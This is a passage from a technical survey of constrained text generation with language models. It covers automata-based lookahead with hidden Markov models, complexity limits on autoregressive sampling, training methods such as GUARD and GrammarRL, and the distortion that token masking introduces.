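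An NFA can be far smaller than a DFA for the same constraint. Sun and Meel give the example of requiring the kth token from the end to be one of certain keywords. If the length of the text isn't known in advance, an NFA needs about k states, while a DFA needs about 2ᵏ (about a million for k = 20) because it must track which of the last k tokens were keywords. However, an NFA can accept the same text by several routes, and the backward table would count the text once for each route. Dang and colleagues prove that combining an HMM with a DFA gives exactly the conditioned HMM, whereas using an NFA weights each text by its number of accepting routes.

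No finite automaton can check brackets nested to an unlimited depth, as in JSON or SQL. A pushdown automaton can, because it also has a stack. It adds a symbol to the stack when a bracket opens and removes one when a bracket closes. If the depth is limited, a finite automaton can also check the brackets, but it needs a separate state for every possible stack. With two kinds of bracket nested 20 deep, there are about a million possible stacks that are 20 symbols high.

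*Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) avoids this growth by computing, for each stack symbol separately, the probability that it comes off the stack after exactly one token, after two, and so on. Because a stack empties from the top down, the method can combine these probabilities one symbol at a time instead of tabulating whole stacks. It can therefore condition an HMM exactly, in polynomial time, on any deterministic context-free grammar, a class that covers most programming and data languages.

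### Why a simple automaton is not enough for a neural language model

Pachet and Roy's theorem holds even for a constraint that only counts tokens, because the difficulty comes from the model. A neural language model's state is the whole prefix, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would need 2.5 billion rows for two-token prefixes and 125 trillion for three-token prefixes.

A program could merge two prefixes into one row if the model gave the same probabilities to every continuation of both. Pachet and Roy point out that autoregressive models in general have no bounded summary of the prefix that would allow this. Making the automaton smaller doesn't help, because the number of prefixes stays the same.

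### What a yes-or-no verifier makes possible

A perfect process verifier checks whether a prefix can still become a valid text. This gives much less information than a completion probability, but it can still save an exponential amount of work, as in the earlier example of 30 fair bits that must all be 1. Botta and colleagues give the general formula for D fair bits when the only valid string is all zeros. A sampler that redraws each bit until the verifier accepts it needs 2D calls to the model on average, while rejection sampling needs D × 2ᴰ.

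The sampler also gets the proportions right here, but only because there is a single valid string. Botta and colleagues show what happens when there are several, using the constraint that at least one bit is 0. Seven three-bit strings are valid, and each should have probability 1/7. The verifier rejects only 111, so the sampler always follows 11 with a 0. The string 110 therefore has probability 1/4, and each of the others has probability 1/8. The verifier accepts either first bit, although the completion probability is 1 after a 0 and 3/4 after a 1.

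A yes-or-no verifier is therefore enough to find a valid text, provided the model can produce the continuations that the verifier checks for. Botta and colleagues remark that a valid text is often all one wants, for instance a proof or a program. But sampling valid texts in the right proportions requires the completion probabilities, at least up to a common factor.

Perfect verifiers are available for some constraints. Dang and colleagues compute one for any finite automaton by running the backward recursion with "possible" and "impossible" in place of probabilities. Their version also tracks how many tokens remain, so it blocks an opening bracket when there is no room left to close it. For the knapsack constraint, deciding whether a prefix can be completed to satisfy the constraint is NP-hard.

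### Using a hidden Markov model to look ahead

If the language model's own completion probabilities are infeasible to compute, one can either learn to estimate them for a particular constraint or compute them exactly in a simpler model. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach with a system named GeLaTo. It samples many texts from the language model and fits an HMM to them, a form of distillation. At each step of generation, it applies the next-token rule with the HMM's completion probabilities.

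GeLaTo computes the HMM's completion probabilities exactly, so a token that rules out every valid text gets a weight of zero, and the output always meets the constraint. The method is approximate because it uses these probabilities in place of the language model's. The HMM is trained without the constraint, so the same HMM works for any constraint that the algorithm can handle.

A sampler can meet the constraint every time and still produce texts in the wrong proportions. Suppose we still generated bits with the four-bit Markov chain but looked ahead with a surrogate in which all bits are independent and fair. The surrogate's completion probability is 1/2 at every position before the last, whatever the bits so far, so it has no effect until the final step. Every text would still end in 1, but the first bit would be 1 only 50% of the time instead of 75.6%, and the string 1111 would have probability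 0.405 instead of 0.729.

GeLaTo's main test was CommonGen, a benchmark that gives three to five keywords and asks for a natural sentence containing all of them in any inflected form. The language model was GPT-2 Large, and the HMM had 4,096 hidden states. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely the output matches sentences written by people. Without training on the task, GeLaTo scored 29.0 and A*esque decoding, a search method, scored 28.6. GeLaTo's sentences always contained all the keywords, while A*esque's contained 97.1% of them on average. After training on the task, GeLaTo scored 34.1 and A*esque scored 28.2.

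Zhang and colleagues also found that GeLaTo's BLEU score rose as the HMM's fit to the language model improved, which supports the idea behind the method. But they used beam search, which looks for high-probability sentences, and then kept the best one. The scores therefore measure the quality of selected sentences, not how close GeLaTo's samples would be to the target distribution.

GeLaTo's algorithm handled only keyword constraints. Its successor Ctrl-G, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024, accepts any DFA and uses much larger HMMs, with 32,768 hidden states. As in GeLaTo, conditioning is exact for the HMM but approximate for the language model. On CommonGen, without training on the keywords, Ctrl-G scored 31.5 BLEU, compared with 29.0 for GeLaTo.

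The main experiment was on story editing. It compared TULU2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model guided by Ctrl-G, with GPT-4, which received the constraints in its prompt. The 800 test cases asked for a continuation of a passage or an insertion into one, and most required certain phrases, a certain number of words, or both. Human raters judged the quality of the text without knowing the constraints. The table gives averages. An output counts as satisfactory if it met the constraints and scored above 3 out of 5 for quality.

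| | Continuation: GPT-4 | Continuation: Ctrl-G | Insertion: GPT-4 | Insertion: Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 4.08 | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Met the constraints | 57% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Satisfactory overall | 56% | 92% | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, so Ctrl-G's advantage there comes entirely from meeting the constraints. For insertions, Ctrl-G did better on both quality and meeting the constraints, even though TULU2 saw only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so the HMM alone steered the insertion towards it. Newer models follow instructions better than GPT-4, but the comparison shows that a mediocre estimate of the future text can be very useful. Each system generated 128 candidates per case and submitted the most probable one, so this experiment doesn't test the proportions either.

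*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) also uses a distilled HMM, but to steer the texts that a language model generates during reinforcement learning. It distils the HMM only once, from the initial model, so the approximation may get worse as training changes the model.

### How much an HMM can carry forward

In an HMM, the continuation depends on the prefix only through the current hidden state. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, prove that the information shared between prefix and continuation is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states. This limit is 15 bits for Ctrl-G, which has 32,768 states, and 12 bits for GeLaTo, which has 4,096. Raising the limit by one bit requires doubling the number of states, which roughly quadruples the computation.

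In practice, HMMs may not even use the capacity they have. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave an HMM the prefix "they fired the coach after just one" and then replaced "coach" with "employee". Its next-word probabilities hardly changed, although "season" is much more plausible in the sentence about the coach.

Their remedy is to summarise the past with the language model and use the HMM only for the future. A small extra layer converts the language model's internal representation of the prefix into probabilities for the hidden states, and the backward table is unchanged. The 15-bit limit still applies, but the available bits are better used when the language model determines them. On CommonGen, this change raised the BLEU score from 29.0 with a standard HMM to 32.1.

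Yidou-Weng and colleagues also used the method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. It lowered the average toxicity of the model's texts from 0.254 to 0.015 and increased decoding time by 14%. Looking ahead with a standard HMM already lowered toxicity to 0.016, so nearly all of the improvement comes from looking ahead at all.

### Approximate counting for larger automata

Sun and Meel address the other limit of Ctrl-G, the size of the DFA. Although exact counting is intractable for NFAs, a fast randomised algorithm can approximate the number of accepted texts of a given length to within any chosen percentage. Their system, NFA-LM, adapts this algorithm to texts weighted by an HMM. It works backwards, storing random samples of valid endings for each combination of NFA state and hidden state. To avoid counting an ending twice, it assigns each ending to a single standard route through the automaton.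 This makes the HMM's completion probabilities approximate too, but with a guaranteed bound on the error.

The evaluation of NFA-LM used 500 constraints chosen to be hard for DFAs, with a limit of 256 seconds per constraint. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model. XGrammar is a widely used program for token masking. GPT-5.6 Luna, another language model, graded the quality of the valid outputs from 1 to 4.

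| Method | Constraints met | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone | 227 of 500 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | 500 of 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 217 of 500 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 500 of 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed only by running out of time or memory, mostly on the larger automata. Its quality score covers only the cases it finished, so it isn't directly comparable with NFA-LM's. XGrammar's low score reflects texts that met the constraint as late as possible. One repeated the word "end" dozens of times before the required keyword appeared just short of the length limit.

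NFA-LM's guarantee can be too loose to be informative. If each completion probability has a relative error of at most ε, the total variation distance from exact HMM guidance is at most n × ε for a text of n tokens. The experiments used ε = 0.1 and texts of up to 64 tokens, so the bound can reach 6.4, even though total variation distance never exceeds 1. In the 232 cases where brute force could compute the exact values, the worst relative error was only about 0.003. If that held throughout, the bound for 64 tokens would be about 0.2.

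The guarantee also doesn't cover the gap between the HMM and the language model, as Sun and Meel acknowledge. No method in this family bounds that gap, so Dang and colleagues use the HMM-guided distribution only as a proposal and correct its samples with importance weights that account for the language model's actual probabilities.

### Constraints that only a neural classifier can check

The toxicity experiment with GPT-2 worked because its classifier adds up a separate score for each token, and the backward recursion can compute such a sum. It can't handle a neural classifier that scores the text as a whole. Ahmed and colleagues designed SConE for such classifiers, and it simplifies both the model and the classifier.

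For each likely next token, SConE first drafts one possible continuation with a fast auxiliary model. Around this draft it builds a simplified distribution in which the tokens are independent: the probabilities at each position depend on the rest of the draft, but not on what the other positions turn out to be. Under independence, averages are easy to compute exactly. SConE computes the average embedding of a text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the classifier. It then evaluates the classifier on the draft and uses its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the embedding changes, to estimate the classifier's average score over all the texts near the draft:

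average score ≈ score of the draft + gradient × (average embedding − embedding of the draft)

This estimate replaces the completion probability in the next-token rule. The method computes only the average embedding exactly. Treating tokens as independent is a crude model of language, and the linear formula is accurate only for texts on which the classifier behaves much as it does on the draft. SConE therefore can't guarantee that a text meets the constraint.

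SConE nevertheless did well in tests with Llama-3.2 1B on 400 prompts, half of them toxic. The model wrote ten continuations of each prompt. At least one was toxic for 37.25% of prompts with ordinary sampling, 2.75% when Ahmed and colleagues generated several candidates for each continuation and kept the one that the classifier rated best, and 0.25% with SConE. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the texts are under a larger language model, rose from 12.2 with ordinary sampling to 14.9 with SConE. When the aim was to produce toxic text instead, SConE succeeded on 93.75% of prompts and picking the best candidate on 62.5%, but SConE's perplexity reached 23.9. The same classifier steered and graded the texts, so some of the success may come from texts that it misjudged.

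## Can a retrained model reproduce the conditioned distribution?

The methods so far leave the language model unchanged and steer it during generation. One could instead retrain the model so that its ordinary samples already follow the target distribution. The exact next-token rule gives the probabilities this model would need, but a network must compute them in reasonable time and with a reasonable number of weights. For some models and constraints, no network can do this if standard assumptions of complexity theory hold. Retraining can still bring a model close enough to the target that rejection sampling takes far less computation.

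The earlier hardness argument applies to a program that must handle every model and constraint, so it leaves open whether a retrained model can reproduce the conditioned distribution. Retraining deals with one model and one constraint, both known in advance, and there is no limit on how long training may take, so the weights could store the results of an enormous computation.

### Why exact reproduction fails in general

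Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, showed that even unlimited training is not always enough. They study distributions for which a program can quickly compute the probability of any complete text, up to a common factor. A conditioned language model defines such a distribution if the base model and the constraint are easy to compute, because p(x) × φ(x) is then easy to compute too. They prove that for some distributions of this kind, no model whose number of weights grows only polynomially with the length of the text can compute the next-token probabilities in polynomial time, however those weights are obtained.

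The proof assumes that no polynomial-time program can solve NP-complete problems, even when given an advice string of polynomial length for each input length. The trained weights serve as this advice. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The theorem does not cover models with exponentially many weights, because they can store every answer in a table.

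Kim and colleagues state a version specifically for conditioning. If P ≠ NP, there are an efficient autoregressive model and a quickly checkable constraint whose target distribution no efficient autoregressive model matches. In their proof, each text contains a problem followed by a proposed solution:

1. The base model writes a formula, a separator and a string of bits. It gives every formula and every assignment some probability, so it can be as simple as a generator of random symbols.
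2. The constraint accepts a text if it has this form and the bits satisfy the formula. For the formula (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃), it accepts 110 and rejects 010.
3. Suppose an efficient autoregressive model gives positive probability to exactly the valid texts.
4. To test whether a formula is satisfiable, we compute the probability that this model writes the formula and then the separator, which takes one multiplication per token. The result is positive exactly when some valid text starts this way, so exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

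This would be a fast algorithm for satisfiability, so no such model exists if P ≠ NP.

The proof depends on the difference between zero and a tiny positive number, which matters little in practice. The output layer of a standard language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so it can't exactly match a target distribution that forbids anything, whether or not P equals NP. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alone therefore never guarantees that the output satisfies a constraint. However, Lin and colleagues also prove that some distributions have non-zero next-token probabilities that are hard to approximate within a constant factor, even for randomised programs.

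These theorems are worst-case results, because they require the model to be right after every prefix, including formulas that it would almost never write. A model that fails only on rare, difficult formulas could be very close to the target in total variation distance. The theorems also don't cover everyday constraints. Kim and colleagues know of no way to build an exact autoregressive model even for the constraint that one particular word never appears, but they have not proved it impossible.

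### A number followed by its prime factors

Ruling out close approximations as well requires texts that are hard to continue on average. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) credits Wu (2023) with a simple example, in which the text is a number followed by its prime factors, such as "8633 = 89 × 97".

An ordinary program can easily generate such texts by picking two random primes, multiplying them and printing the product before the primes. A left-to-right model that has just written the product has only that number to work from, so it must factor it to write the primes. If the model did this reliably, anyone could factor a number by giving it to the model as a prefix and reading the continuation.

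The factoring example is also a case of conditioning. The base model writes random digits in the example's format, and the constraint checks that the last two numbers are primes in increasing order whose product is the first. All valid texts of a given length are then equally likely. The base model is trivial and the constraint is quick to check, but an efficient autoregressive model can reproduce the conditioned distribution only if factoring is easy.

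Unlike the proof of Kim and colleagues, this argument does not require the model to compute probabilities, so it also covers models that draw each token by a random procedure without computing its probability.

The argument also covers approximate models. A general result by Arnon and colleagues implies that if the KL divergence from the target to the model is D bits, the model factors a random product correctly with probability at least 2⁻ᴰ. Even a poor approximation, with a divergence of 10 bits, would factor about one number in a thousand. The same reasoning works for any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. The text then consists of the function's output followed by the input.

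This stronger conclusion requires a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. They might not exist even if P ≠ NP, although most of modern cryptography depends on them. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Arnon and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Levin showing that if every efficient function were easy to invert on average, left-to-right sampling would be feasible for every distribution that an efficient program can sample.

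### How much error is unavoidable

Arnon and colleagues also give an exact criterion for when an efficient left-to-right sampler can approximate a distribution closely. The criterion compares how unpredictable the tokens actually are with how unpredictable they are to a program with limited computing power.

The entropy of the next token is the average number of bits of information it adds to the text so far, and these entropies add up to the entropy of the whole text. Suppose we replace the next token, one position at a time, with the most random substitute that no small circuit can tell from the real token when it also sees the prefix. The next-block pseudoentropy is the sum of the substitutes' entropies over all positions, and the next-block pseudoentropy gap is the amount by which this sum exceeds the true entropy.

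The gap between pseudoentropy and entropy is very large for a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has 1,000, the output's entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the output. Its pseudoentropy is about 1,000 bits, because efficient tests can't distinguish it from 1,000 coin flips, so the gap is at least about 872 bits.

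The theorem is that an efficient left-to-right sampler with small KL error exists exactly when this gap is small. Arnon and colleagues trace the equivalence to Vadhan and Zheng (2012) and Agrawal and colleagues (2019), and add a precise quantitative statement and proof.

One half of the theorem has a short explanation. A model's loss on a token is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the token that comes next. Summed over the text, this loss exceeds the true entropy by exactly the KL divergence from the target to the model. An efficient model's loss must be about the same on substitutes as on real tokens, since otherwise the loss could be used to tell them apart. No model's loss on the substitutes can be below their entropy, so the KL divergence is at least about as large as the gap. For the pseudorandom generator, an efficient model can do little better than flip a coin for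 every bit.

No training method can overcome a large gap, because the theorem holds even when the sampler's designer knows the target distribution completely. A small gap guarantees that a sampler of polynomial size exists, but that sampler may still be impractically large, and training may not find it. There is also no obvious way to measure the gap for an actual language model and constraint, because the gap's definition refers to all small circuits.

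### Hidden working and other writing orders

The factoring example becomes easy if the sampler can store information it hasn't written. It can pick the primes, store them, write their product and then write the primes. Arnon and colleagues call such information private state. A language model has none if everything it keeps between steps depends only on the prompt and the text so far.

A small amount of private state makes little difference. Arnon and colleagues prove that a sampler without private state can closely imitate one with k bits of it if the stateless sampler is about 2ᵏ times as large. The stateless sampler simulates many runs of the original along the visible text, keeps those whose tokens match, and uses them to estimate which private states are likely. The factor is about a thousand for 10 bits and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits. They also show that any method that estimates an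 unknown state distribution from independent samples needs a number of samples proportional to 2ᵏ, but this doesn't rule out a more efficient method of another kind.

A language model can obtain plenty of private state by writing hidden text before its answer, as reasoning models do. In the factoring example, it would write the primes in the hidden text and then begin the visible answer with their product. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text after the answer adds no power, since the model has already chosen every visible token by then.

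Hidden text can make the probability of a visible answer intractable to compute, because that probability is a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to the answer. Lin and colleagues compare four families of models, each of which has a different drawback. In their comparison, an energy-based model is a program that scores complete texts without normalising the scores, such as a base model multiplied by a constraint.

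| Model family | Polynomial number of weights | Fast scoring of a given text | Fast sampling | Constraints for which it can give positive probability to exactly the valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some quickly checkable ones |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | all quickly checkable ones |
| Autoregressive with hidden text | yes | no | yes | all in NP |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any |

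For example, a model with hidden text can generate every satisfiable formula and no unsatisfiable ones. It writes an assignment in the hidden text, then outputs a formula that the assignment satisfies. This works because the model chooses the formula. If a user instead supplies the formula in the prompt and asks for a satisfying assignment, hidden text of polynomial length is not enough if P ≠ NP. Hidden text therefore helps only with targets that some efficient program could sample.

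A different writing order can also help. Arnon and colleagues analyse samplers that can insert each new token anywhere in the text. Such a sampler needs no private state, because it can write the two primes first and then insert their product in front of them. Writing from right to left would also work for this example. No fixed order works for the output of a pseudorandom generator, but inserting tokens anywhere works for some generators. The sampler writes random bits, computes a seed from them and appends the generator's output for that seed. It then inserts more random bits among the original ones so a reader can no longer recover the seed.

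Free insertion also has limits. If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist, there are distributions that an ordinary program can sample easily but an efficient insertion sampler without private state cannot. Conditioning in another order would also require a model that generates in that order and gives texts the same probabilities as the base model. A standard left-to-right model doesn't provide one.

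### Training towards the target and rejecting the rest

Kim and colleagues respond to their impossibility theorem with GUARD, a method that combines training with rejection sampling. GUARD first trains an autoregressive model a′ to approximate the target g, then draws texts from a′ until one meets the constraint. Every output is valid, and sampling takes few draws because valid texts are much more common under a′ than under the base model.

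The output distribution, g′, is a′ restricted to valid texts. If A is the acceptance rate, the probability that a text from a′ is valid, then g′(x) = a′(x)/A for every valid x. It follows that

log(g(x)/a′(x)) = log(g(x)/g′(x)) + log(1/A).

Averaging both sides over texts from g, all of which are valid, gives

KL(g || a′) = KL(g || g′) − log A.

The divergence that remains after training thus splits into two parts. KL(g || g′) is the distortion in the final output, and −log A reflects how much sampling is needed. Neither part can be negative, so reducing the total lowers the upper limit on each.

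Suppose training brings KL(g || a′) down to 1.0 nat and half of the model's texts are valid. Rejection sampling then takes two draws per output on average. The invalid texts account for −log 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, of the divergence, which leaves about 0.31 nats of distortion among the valid texts. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the output is within 0.39 of the target. If 90% of the texts were valid at the same total divergence, sampling would take fewer draws, but the distortion would be about 0.89 nats. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of a good approximation. For the base model before retraining, the whole divergence of log(1/Z) comes from invalid texts, which rejection removes, so the output has no distortion.

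Kim and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining a′. Prompting the model to satisfy the constraint requires no training. Supervised fine-tuning trains on valid texts sampled from the base model, but only one sample in 435 is valid, so a budget of 800,000 samples yields about 1,800 training texts.

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a′ on samples that a′ generates during training. For each valid sample x, it raises the probability of x by an amount proportional to g(x)/a′(x), so the increase is largest for texts that a′ produces too rarely. As a′ improves, more of its samples are valid. The best results came from starting DPG with a model fine-tuned on valid outputs from the prompted model, which avoids the early phase when almost no samples are valid.

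GUARD was tested on the two tasks described earlier: generating texts that contain "amazing" and generating stories that turn from gloomy to happy. The similarity scores in the table are averages over pairs of texts from the same method, so a lower score means more variety.

| | "Amazing" (Gemma-2B) | Happy ending (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid texts from the base model | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Valid texts after GUARD training | 41.6% | 30.6% |
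| Similarity, target distribution | 0.365 | 0.876 |
| Similarity, GUARD | 0.372 | 0.868 |
| Similarity, prompting and rejecting | 0.488 | 0.956 |

Training raised the acceptance rate about 180-fold on the first task and 60-fold on the second, and the variety of the outputs hardly changed. For "amazing", the remaining divergence KL(g || g′) was 0.633, compared with 6.06 for a sampler that forced the word in as the last token whenever it hadn't appeared earlier.

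A divergence of 0.633 is still not negligible. It means a typical text from the target is nearly twice as likely under the target as under GUARD, and Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the total variation distance is below 0.57. The similarity scores are reassuring, but they would miss many kinds of distortion.

Training GUARD takes 800,000 samples. With the same number of samples, rejection sampling from the base model would produce about 1,800 exact draws from the target. Counting samples alone, GUARD therefore saves computation only for someone who needs more than about 1,800 texts, and the gradient updates raise that threshold. GUARD must also be retrained for each new constraint, whereas GeLaTo and Ctrl-G can reuse their hidden Markov models. But GUARD accepts any constraint that a program can check, including one that depends on how a neural classifier labels the whole text.

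### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

Supervised fine-tuning and DPG both minimise KL(g || a′), the divergence from the target to the model. This is an average over texts from the target, so it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any valid text the target can produce. The opposite divergence, KL(a′ || g), is an average over the model's own texts. It becomes infinite if the model can write anything invalid, but valid texts that the model never writes add nothing to it.

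The difference matters when the model can't match the target exactly. Suppose the target produces 00 and 11 with probability 1/2 each, but the model must choose its two bits independently.

| What training minimises | Best model | Value at the best model | Acceptance rate | Output after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(target \|\| model) | two fair bits | log 2 | 1/2 | 00 and 11 equally often |
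| KL(model \|\| target) | always 00, or always 11 | log 2 | 1 | only one of the two |

Minimising KL(target || model) produces a model that generates both valid strings but also some invalid ones. Rejecting the invalid ones restores the target exactly in this example. Minimising KL(model || target) instead produces a model that avoids the invalid strings by dropping one of the valid ones, and rejection can't recover a string that the model never generates.

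Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works in the second direction. Its objective is the average reward minus β × KL(model || base). Substituting the target g(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z turns this into

β × log Z − β × KL(model || g).

Z doesn't depend on the model, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(model || g).

For a constraint, the reward can be 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal model then keeps the base model's proportions among valid texts but still produces some invalid ones. With β = 0.1, a valid text's probability grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to an invalid one's. If one in 435 of the base model's texts is valid, about 98% of the ideal model's texts are valid, but with β = 0.2 only about 25% are. A smaller β brings the ideal model closer to the conditioned distribution.

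In principle, a model flexible enough to represent g has the same optimum in both directions, g itself. In practice, a model can drop valid texts because its capacity is limited and training stops short of the optimum. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own samples, so once the model stops producing some kind of valid text, it gets no reward for that kind and has no signal to start producing it again. DPG also samples from the model and can miss a kind of text for the same reason. But when DPG does sample a text that the model has made too unlikely, the weight g(x)/a′(x) is large and strongly raises that text's probability.

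### Training for good outputs rather than correct proportions

Some methods train a model for constrained generation but not to reproduce the conditioned distribution. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the quality of text a model writes under a grammar. Token masking keeps every output valid during training and use, so training only has to teach the model which valid outputs are good.

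For each input, the model generates three outputs by random sampling and one by beam search. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output in two ways. The direct reward is the average log-probability per token of the output given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability per token of the input given the output, which is high when the output preserves the input's information. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others for the same input, and penalizes the model for moving away from the original. This training doesn't need any correct answers written by people.

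The optimum of this objective differs from the conditioned distribution. If the reward were the full log-probability log p(x), the ideal model would give valid texts probabilities proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, a valid text twice as likely as another under the base model would become four times as likely. Rewarding likelihood thus shifts probability towards texts that were already probable. GrammarRL's length-normalised and reverse rewards change the proportions further.

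Tuccio and colleagues tested the method with Llama models on translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. All scores are out of 100. F1 combines the share of correct answers that the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely permitted token.

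| Task | Model size | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses (BLEU) | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts (F1) | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names (F1) | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding in every setting, by 9.8 points on average over three model sizes, with no extra computation per output after training. Beam search with the untrained model remained better at finding names. Consistent gains required both rewards. With only the reverse reward, for example, the 8B model's score for names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

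The 1B model was also compared with importance sampling, which drew ten outputs per input and weighted them to correct the bias from token masking. GrammarRL scored higher on glosses (55.4 against 30.2) and names (57.7 against 51.1), but lower on abstracts (40.0 against 44.2). These results don't show how useful exact conditioning would be, because ten samples give only a rough correction, the weights also included the reverse likelihood, and the test scored a single chosen output rather than the proportions of different outputs across many samples.

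Changing the grammar requires retraining the model, as changing the constraint does for GUARD. Tuccio and colleagues suggest using the trained model as a proposal for methods that do target the conditioned distribution. Importance weights would then correct the proportions that the rewards changed, and a better proposal might reduce the number of samples needed.

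## What goes wrong when invalid tokens are simply blocked?

Token masking guarantees valid syntax with little extra computation, but it generally produces valid texts in the wrong proportions. It allows any token that can still lead to a valid text, however improbable that text is. The sampler can therefore generate a prefix that the base model would almost never complete validly, and the mask then forces it to write whatever valid ending remains.

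### How a parser supplies the allowed tokens

Masking is the standard method in software for structured output. Programs such as XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines run a parser alongside the language model. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes, the parser's state records where the text so far stands in the grammar. The program uses this state to find which grammar symbols can come next and which tokens in the model's vocabulary fit them. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and draws the next token. It allows the end token only when the text is complete, so if the parser is exact, every text that ends is valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) points out that this works with any autoregressive model and any way of choosing tokens, as long as the program can access the next-token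 probabilities.

Blocking invalid tokens is fiddly because tokens and grammar symbols don't line up. Özgü and colleagues describe a model that writes the operator "bvand" in pieces, starting with "b" and "v". The parser doesn't advance until the operator is complete, so a second component, the lexer, has to track which operators start with "bv". A single token can also cover several symbols, such as a quotation mark and a colon in JSON. If the mask blocks such tokens, the model has to spell the same text in an unusual way, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) handles the problem by computing in advance which sequences of grammar symbols the vocabulary can produce, which keeps the check at each step fast.

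Masking adds very little computation. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, Mistral-7B took an average of 2.97 seconds to generate a bit-vector expression with SynCode's masking and 3.40 seconds with no constraint. These times also depend on output length, so they don't mean that masking saves time.

### The masked distribution and the target

Let m(u) be the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens after the prefix u. Masking draws an allowed token a with probability

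q(a | u) = p(a | u) / m(u),

whereas the exact rule is

g(a | u) = p(a | u) × c(ua) / c(u).

Masking omits the completion probability c(ua). Park and colleagues describe it as an approximation that replaces every non-zero c(ua) with 1, so a token that leads to a valid text once in a billion tries gets the same factor as one that always does.

In the five-bit example, where the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1, masking starts with 0 half the time and then blocks every further 1. It therefore produces 00000 with probability 1/2 and each of the other strings with probability 1/32, while the target gives each of the seventeen strings probability 1/17. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2 − 1/17 = 15/34, or about 0.44.

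The error grows with length. With n bits there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 valid strings, so the all-zero string should have probability 1/(2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1). For 20 bits that is 1/524,289, but masking still produces the string half the time. If the base model started 99% of its 20-bit strings with 0, masking would produce the all-zero string 99% of the time, although its correct probability would be about 0.0002.

This can happen with only two valid texts. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives an example in which they are "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it ends the text with probability 0.1, and after "b" it completes "ba" with probability 0.01. Masking produces "ba" 40% of the time, but the correct rate is 0.004/(0.06 + 0.004), or about 6%.

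*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a masked step has the correct probabilities exactly when all the allowed tokens have the same completion probability. If the completion probabilities differ by at most a factor of two, the masked probability of each token is within a factor of two of the correct one. Even small errors can multiply over a long text.

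### The weight that corrects a masked sample

The probability of a whole text under masking is the product of its masked token probabilities:

q(x) = p(x) / [m(u₀) × m(u₁) × … × m(uₙ₋₁)],

where u₀ is the empty prefix, u₁ is the first token, and so on. Call the product in the brackets w(x). Then p(x) = q(x) × w(x), and dividing by Z gives the target:

g(x) = q(x) × w(x) / Z.

So w(x), the product over all steps of the probability left after masking, is the importance weight of a masked sample, up to the constant Z. Calculating it takes almost no extra computation, because the program already has to add up the allowed probabilities at each step. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Jia Li and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same products by comparing the probabilities of two valid texts under masking and under the base model.

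Masking removes no probability at the first step of 00000 and half of it at each of the next four, so the string's weight is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. It removes nothing at any step of a string that starts with 1, so every such string has weight 1.

| String | Masked probability | Weight | Product | Product divided by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 |

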